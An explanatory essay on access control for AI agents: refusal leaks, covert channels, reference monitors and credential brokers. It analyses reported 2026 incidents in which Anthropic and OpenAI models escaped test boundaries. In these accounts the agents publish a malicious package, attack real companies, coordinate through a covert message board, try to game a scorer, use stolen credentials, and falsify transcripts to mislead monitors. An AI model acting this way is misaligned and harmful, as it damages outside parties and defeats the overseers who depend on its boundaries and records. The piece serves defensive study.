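Refusing a call doesn't always prevent a leak. Suppose an injected instruction tells Nancy Smith's agent to open a patient's psychiatric record. The hospital's system refuses the call and returns an error message that Smith may not view psychiatric records. The agent now has evidence that the patient has a psychiatric record, and it can include that evidence in an email that the policy permits.

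*Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes this kind of attack and a monitor meant to stop it. In its example, an agent tries to read a protected password file. The error "permission denied" shows that the file exists, whereas "file not found" would show that it doesn't. Ordinary taint tracking misses the leak because the refused call returned no data to label.

This is an implicit flow, like the one from the assignment that never ran in Denning's example. It can happen without any malfunction. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* describes a covert channel as typically a side effect of trusted software working properly.

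Chinaei's monitor, the Agentic Reference Monitor (ARM), keeps a graph of tool calls and the data they return, and also records refusals. It handles the password file like this:

1. The agent tries to read the file, and a fixed rule refuses.
2. ARM adds a refusal node to the graph.
3. The agent calls its email tool. ARM adds an edge from the refusal node to this call, because nobody can tell whether the refusal influenced the model.
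4. ARM searches for a path from any refusal node to the email that includes such an edge. It finds one and refuses the email.

The edge depends only on the order of the calls, so ARM would also block the email if the agent had given up on the file and gone back to answering a customer. Chinaei accepts that ARM may block harmless calls. ARM may also miss leaks several calls later, because the edge goes only to the next call.

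In the published algorithm, every refusal creates a new node, including the refusal of the email, so a single refusal would make ARM refuse every later call and end the agent's work. But if ARM didn't count the refused email as a new refusal, the agent could apparently just send it again. Chinaei suggests adjustable time windows as a possible refinement, though a window would have to last longer than an attacker is willing to wait.

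Chinaei tested ARM on three handwritten attacks. Only one involved a refusal. Another passed untrusted text through a formatting tool, and the third used a contact record that contained an untrusted email address. ARM blocked each in under a millisecond. A simpler monitor, which checked only whether a value had appeared earlier in the session, blocked none. But Chinaei designed each attack so that blocking it required one particular feature of ARM. The test also used no live model and didn't measure how much legitimate work ARM would block. The results are evidence that the rules work as written, but not that ARM would be practical.

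### How much a refusal should explain

Honest agents use the explanations in refusals to recover, as some did with FORGE, so making refusals uninformative to prevent leaks would make recovery harder. Vague refusals don't reliably hide the monitor either. Chinaei cites work in which LLM agents inferred from blocked attempts alone that somebody was monitoring them.

Attribute-based policies make the conflict worse, because their decisions depend on facts about the resource. If the only rule is that agents may send public files, a bare Deny reveals that the file isn't public. An attacker can also make the agent try many files and map out what the company protects. Each yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit. If the system returns either Permit or one of seven reasons for refusal, there are eight possible answers, and each attempt reveals at most three bits.

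A reasonable compromise is to base explanations only on the request, the published policy and facts the agent is already allowed to see. For example, the agent opened the price list itself, so the company can tell it that opening the list bars it from sending external email. For records that Smith may not view, the hospital can return "no record available" whether or not they exist, and log the real reason where only administrators can read it.

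This does make mistakes harder to fix, because Smith can't tell a mistyped name from a missing permission. The system also has to take equally long in both cases, or the difference in response time will reveal which one occurred. XACML's "missing attribute" status also needs care, because it can reveal which facts a decision depends on.

When a check fails, Tailor's system returns a code from a short, fixed list to identify that check. The code helps developers find faults, and keeping the list short limits how much each refusal can reveal.

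### How far each defence lowers the capacity

| Defence | What it reduces | What can still leak | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed formats | Choices of wording, order and layout | The choice among permitted values | The agent can't send anything the format doesn't allow for |
| Fewer destinations | The number of outsiders who receive messages | Anything in messages to approved destinations | Some tasks become impossible |
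| Rate limits | The number of bits per day | A small amount each day | Busy periods of honest work slow down |
| Constant timing and size | Information in delays and lengths | Information in the contents | Users wait longer, and the system may send dummy messages |
| Keeping secrets away from outward tools | The secrets that outgoing messages can reveal | Whatever the company lets through | The agent can't use those secrets in its replies |

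Fixed formats can greatly reduce the capacity. If the company replaces free-text emails with a choice of four standard replies, the contents of each reply carry at most 2 bits. Tailor's system rejects messages that don't follow a standard form, which removes most choices of layout, but the agent can still choose between plans.

In tests with small open models, Tailor used a program to recover hidden information from the agents' messages. The program beat guessing by only 2.4 percentage points on summarising tasks, but by 34.5 points on planning and on negotiation. Tailor's remedy is to use public random numbers to choose between equally acceptable plans, so the agent has no choice to exploit. That works only where the software can tell which plans are equally acceptable. It's also slow, since a turn takes a median of 27.5 seconds when the system produces a proof for every message.

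Rate limits slow a leak. If the agent that chooses among 8 permitted calls may make only 10 calls a day, its choices can carry 30 bits a day. Leaking a card number then takes two days, and leaking an encryption key takes nine. The delay helps if the company changes its keys every week or somebody notices the leak in time.

Metere's monitor applies a similar limit to hidden data. Each destination has a budget of suspected hidden bits that refills at a fixed rate, and the monitor delays or blocks suspicious messages once the budget runs out. The monitor deliberately overestimates the number of hidden bits, so a harmless attachment can use up the budget. Reducing the number of destinations also helps, because a hundred destinations with equal budgets can receive a hundred times as much hidden data as one.

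Random delays make timing harder to read, but Metere accepts that only a constant sending rate closes the timing channel completely. Metere leaves constant-rate sending off by default because users would notice the wait. The AgenticOS design groups requests into fixed time windows and pads outputs to standard sizes. It aims to reduce leakage through covert channels to a low, monitorable rate, not to eliminate it.

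Metere tested the monitor against fifteen ways of hiding data in text, images and sound. Fourteen had no measurable capacity left. The fifteenth used a property of images that the monitor couldn't remove without ruining the images. Limiting that property to B levels still leaves up to log₂ B bits per image, or 3 bits when B is 8. These results cover only the methods Metere tried, and an attacker who knows the defence can look for others. Metere also points out that an agent can always leak one bit by choosing whether to send a message.

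Keeping secrets away from outward tools is the strongest defence. The agent that writes to vendors can't reveal the prices if it never receives any information from the price list. But the clerk wants the company's secret budget to affect the answer to a quote. A separate program could compare the quote with the budget and pass the agent only "within budget" or "too high". Rushby describes a similar arrangement, in which secret information can reach a less secret part of the system only through a trusted component called a downgrader.

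Even if the agent can give only two answers, each one reveals something about the budget because the answer depends on it. If the budget is one of 1,024 possible prices, a vendor can find it exactly with ten quotes by halving the range each time. Noninterference would require the same answer whatever the budget was, and the agent would then be useless for this job. The company can limit the leak by answering only three quotes per order. The answers then carry at most 3 bits, and a vendor that halves the range each time still has 128 possible budgets left.

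## Effects beyond the monitored boundary

A company can limit what its agent tells a vendor, but it can't control what the vendor does with the answer. Every check works at some boundary, such as the tool call, the kernel or the edge of a virtual machine, and an agent can cause harm on the far side of it. Suppose the purchasing clerk's agent helps to order parts. A supplier could receive an order that nobody should have placed in four ways:

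- The company tries the agent out on a practice copy of its ordering system, but somebody has left the copy connected to the real supplier.
- The agent finds another customer's password online, and the supplier's website accepts an order under that customer's name.
- The agent isn't allowed to place orders over $1,000, so it asks the finance department's agent, which is.
- The agent wrongly reports that stock is running out, and the clerk places the order personally.

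The check on the company's ordering tool could work perfectly in all four cases. Such failures happened in two groups of incidents in 2026, at Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies were measuring how well their models could attack computers, so they had switched off safeguards that normally block such attacks.

### A simulation that was connected to the internet

Anthropic gave its models capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompts described the setting as a simulation without internet access. An outside partner had built the environments, and a misconfiguration left them connected to the internet. Anthropic disclosed three resulting incidents in July. In its September assessment, Anthropic added a fourth:

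- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's live database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the exercise's fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
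- An internal research model broke into outside accounts, then stopped when it concluded that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

The failed assumption was a single environment attribute, "this is a simulation". A better policy language would not have helped, because a rule that permits attacks inside a simulation returns Permit in XACML, Cedar or Datalog if the people who supply that attribute wrongly say it is true.

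None of the prompts specified which systems were in scope. A better policy, with a list of permitted network addresses enforced outside the model, would have blocked the attacks whether or not anyone knew that the internet was real. The list would have needed addresses rather than company names, because Opus 4.7 took the matching name as a sign that the real company was part of the exercise.

The models were a poor substitute for such a list. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the tool results from its incident one at a time, the copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly treated about 1% that way in its written reasoning.

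Anthropic also replayed parts of the incident with a reminder that only the named systems were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing in its context, but only 40% of the time when three of its own turns followed the reminder. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. The newer models' rate is much lower, but still far too high to rely on the model to enforce the boundary.

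The false information could also mislead a second check. Anthropic tested new monitors that review a model's reasoning after the event. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning kept describing the environment as simulated, and the monitors accepted that description.

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), in a separate incident the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model then took unauthorised actions on the live internet. A test for an accidental connection would therefore not have helped.

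### Isolated agents with a shared server

OpenAI's incident began with ExploitGym, a test in which agents try to turn a specified software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in separate sandboxes without direct internet access. They could install software from a shared internal package repository, a server that supplies copies of public packages.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is a study of the incident for the independent evaluator METR. It found that agents could leave each other messages on the repository using only the permissions needed to install packages. About 1,200 agents used this message board between July 8 and July 13, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models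 and datasets.

Many of the tasks on the board were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. The agents wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it, and hoped to find clues at Hugging Face. They expected the scorer to check their transcripts for signs of cheating. OpenAI hadn't switched on any such check, so a cheating method the agents had worked out within hours would have earned full marks.

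The failed assumption was that an agent is isolated if it has no direct internet connection. OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent's attempt to connect directly, but the agent then got out through a previously unknown flaw in the repository. The message board was what Lampson called a storage channel.

Any policy language could express a stricter rule that let agents download packages and do nothing else. That rule would have closed the main message board. But the agents found several other ways to communicate through the same server, and a rule about requests gives little protection when a flaw makes the server do something the rule's author didn't expect.

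Fixing one flaw at a time didn't work either. After heavy agent traffic caused an outage on July 4, OpenAI blocked the weaknesses it had found and switched to a fresh copy of the repository, which erased the old messages. Testing resumed on July 7, and agents were exchanging messages again the next day.

### Systems that accepted the request

The agents' escape from the sandbox did more harm because an outside system accepted their requests. One agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. The credentials were valid, so Hugging Face's system treated requests that used them as coming from those users. The agents then exploited flaws in Hugging Face's software, ran code on 41 of its production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

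Hugging Face's access check relied on the assumption that whoever presents a credential acts for its owner. The check can also test other attributes, and some of these helped. Hugging Face rejected some requests as automated because of the server they came from, although the agents then looked for ways around the block. A Hugging Face policy that tested more attributes might therefore have slowed the attack. No policy at OpenAI could have changed what Hugging Face accepted, and once the agents were exploiting flaws, they no longer needed Hugging Face's policy to permit their actions.

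Mythos 5 could publish to PyPI without being mistaken for anyone else, because members of the public may register and publish packages. PyPI's registration checks were still useful, since the model spent most of its session trying to get past them. PyPI removed the package within an hour of publication, but 15 machines had already installed it. Anthropic thinks that all 15 belonged to security companies that scan new packages, so the consequences could have been much worse with a package that ordinary users wanted.

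### Agents that pooled their authority

The finance department's agent in the opening example is a confused deputy, and an agent system can refuse its action by tracking where the request came from. The message board was harder to deal with because nobody had designed it as a route between agents. When an agent found a credential, it posted the credential there, and every agent that read the post could then use it.

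Agents also gave each other work. One coordinator sent hundreds of assignments, and some agents passed parts of their assignments on to others. When the board's founder ran low on budget, it handed its notes to another agent with the same task and a much larger budget. Limiting each agent's running time therefore did little to limit the project as a whole.

Each agent's official authority covered one exercise. Many recognised in their reasoning that Hugging Face was out of scope, and most carried on. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined it. One agent's stated reasons were that the task was impossible and its peers were doing it.

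The failed assumption was that an agent acts only on instructions from its own operator. A language for history-based rules, such as the Datalog that FORGE uses, could express a suitable policy, which would refuse any action outside the exercise if it depends on a message from an unapproved agent. But the monitor could have enforced this policy only after somebody had recognised that a listing from a package server contained messages.

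After one agent accidentally impersonated another, the agents developed their own form of authentication. At least 19 agents published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages. A signature could show that two messages came from the same agent, but not that the agent had any right to give orders.

Some agents also learned to make their transcripts show one command while a different one ran. Wijk and colleagues found such substitutions in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. All of these were small tests, but a monitor that relied on those transcripts would have checked the wrong command.

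### What each remedy would have changed

The table applies four common remedies to the two best-documented attacks.

| Remedy | Claude's package on PyPI | OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Give agents no standing credentials | No effect, because the model registered its own account | Little effect, because the agents found other people's credentials online |
| Close outbound traffic by default | Would have stopped it | Would have stopped it only if the package repository offered no way out |
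| Test that the boundary is closed | A simple connection test would have found the fault | The test would have had to find an unknown flaw |
| Check requests at the resource | Delayed the upload and limited its life to an hour | Blocked some requests, and Hugging Face cut the agents off on July 13 |

### A broker that alone can act

A standing credential is a password or key that keeps working from one task to the next. An agent that holds one can skip the company's approval process and contact the target system directly. He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Execution Broker*, propose taking these credentials away from agents. A separate service, the broker, would sit between the agents and the company's infrastructure and be the only component on that route able to change anything.

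In their example, an agent wants to open a network port for a new service:

1. The agent proposes opening port 443 to a particular range of addresses.
2. An admission service compares the proposal with the company's firewall policy and signs a certificate for exactly that change.
3. The agent's software sends the request and the certificate to the broker.
4. The broker checks the signature, the expiry time and the policy version. It also checks that the request matches the certificate, that nobody has revoked or used the certificate, and that the network hasn't changed too much since the approval.
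5. The broker marks the certificate as used and creates a short-lived credential limited to this change. It then makes the change itself and signs a record of the result.

If somebody has retired that part of the network since the approval, the broker refuses at step 4. If the broker crashes when the change may already have happened, the certificate counts as used and the agent has to apply again.

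The broker also refuses if neither the target system nor a proxy the broker controls can enforce a limit in the certificate. This prevents the problem Zhou and Zhang describe, in which a narrow permission turns into a broad credential.

Many of these checks resemble the single-use grants that Wu and colleagues designed for money transfers. He and Yu put more weight on making the broker the only way to act. Let Accept(s) be the set of identities from which system s accepts changes, and let B be the broker's own identity together with those it creates. Leaving aside emergency accounts for staff, the guarantee for s requires

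Accept(s) ⊆ B

A company can arrange this for its own cloud account, though one forgotten administrator key would defeat it. It can't do so for PyPI or for Hugging Face, which has to accept its own users' credentials. A broker therefore controls authority that the company issued, but not authority that an agent finds or creates elsewhere. He and Yu's design also mainly covers changes, so a company worried about leaks would need to put reads behind the broker too.

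### Closing the exits and testing them

Blocking outbound traffic by default limits an agent to destinations on an approved list. This limit applies whether the agent was issued its credentials or found them, since it can't use a stolen password on a website it can't reach. Anthropic thinks its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

Approved destinations remain a risk, and OpenAI's package repository was one of them. OpenAI now plans to isolate, restrict or replace such services. It also plans to stop agents from changing their own network boundary, and to enforce the restrictions in separate layers at the sandbox and across the wider cluster of machines.

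Two layers help most when they fail independently. If each has a 1% chance of failing, the chance that both fail is

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

or one in 10,000. But if both layers allow traffic to the same package repository, a flaw in that repository can defeat both at once, and the calculation no longer applies.

Somebody also has to test the boundary from the inside. For Anthropic's exercises, trying to reach a public website before each run would have exposed the misconfiguration. The same test at OpenAI would have been falsely reassuring, because direct connections were blocked. A useful test there would have had to attack every service an agent could reach, including those the tester considered part of the defences.

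OpenAI is building tools that use its own models to do this regularly. Repetition matters because several unrelated changes over days or weeks can open a boundary, even when none looks dangerous alone. A failed attack still proves little, as Anderson pointed out about tiger teams in 1972. The next model may simply be more persistent than the one that ran the test.

Searching for evidence after an incident is slow. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set in which the model also had internet access, so an incident from January came to light only in August. A wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no other incidents as serious.

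Evidence is useful only if someone acts on it. On June 27, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious network activity. Staff traced it to agents using the repository as a message board, but the on-call responders advised that the test didn't need to stop. The attack on Hugging Face came two weeks later. OpenAI's new plan tells staff to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

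The owner of the resource is the last line of defence and sometimes the only one. Hugging Face revoked credentials and locked the agents out of its systems without needing to know whose agents they were. But an owner often acts only after some harm has happened.

### Harm through people

The incidents offer little evidence about people who act on an agent's text, and none of it involves serious harm. Some OpenAI agents requested access to restricted datasets on Hugging Face, and a few requests succeeded. One agent chose a stolen account because it looked more established and so seemed more likely to be approved. A dataset's owner could check the account's permissions and history, but no attribute showed that an agent was using it.

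Another agent had access to working email credentials and considered writing to a dataset's owner to ask for access. It first asked the message board, where a second agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get around security), and the first agent dropped the idea. No access check prevented the email, so the outcome depended on the judgement of an agent on a board where agents were also coordinating a break-in.

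An access check can restrict whom an agent writes to, how often, and which data it may include. It doesn't establish that a message is true or that the reader ought to follow it. A better policy language would not change this, because a policy tests facts that some source supplies, and often no source knows whether the agent's advice is sound. No access check covers the following harms:

- A clerk orders unnecessary parts because the agent's stock report was wrong.
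- A supervisor reads a misleading explanation and approves a payment that should have been refused.
- An employee reads out a password over the phone because the agent's request sounded convincing.
- A nurse gives a patient the wrong dose because the agent's summary left out a warning.

In the first two cases, another check may run when the person uses a computer to act, but it only checks whether the person is authorized, and they are. In the other two, there may be no computer request to check. The company can require a second person to approve large payments, and that person can compare the agent's explanation with the original invoice. If both people rely on the agent's summary, the payment still goes through because every attribute is correct.
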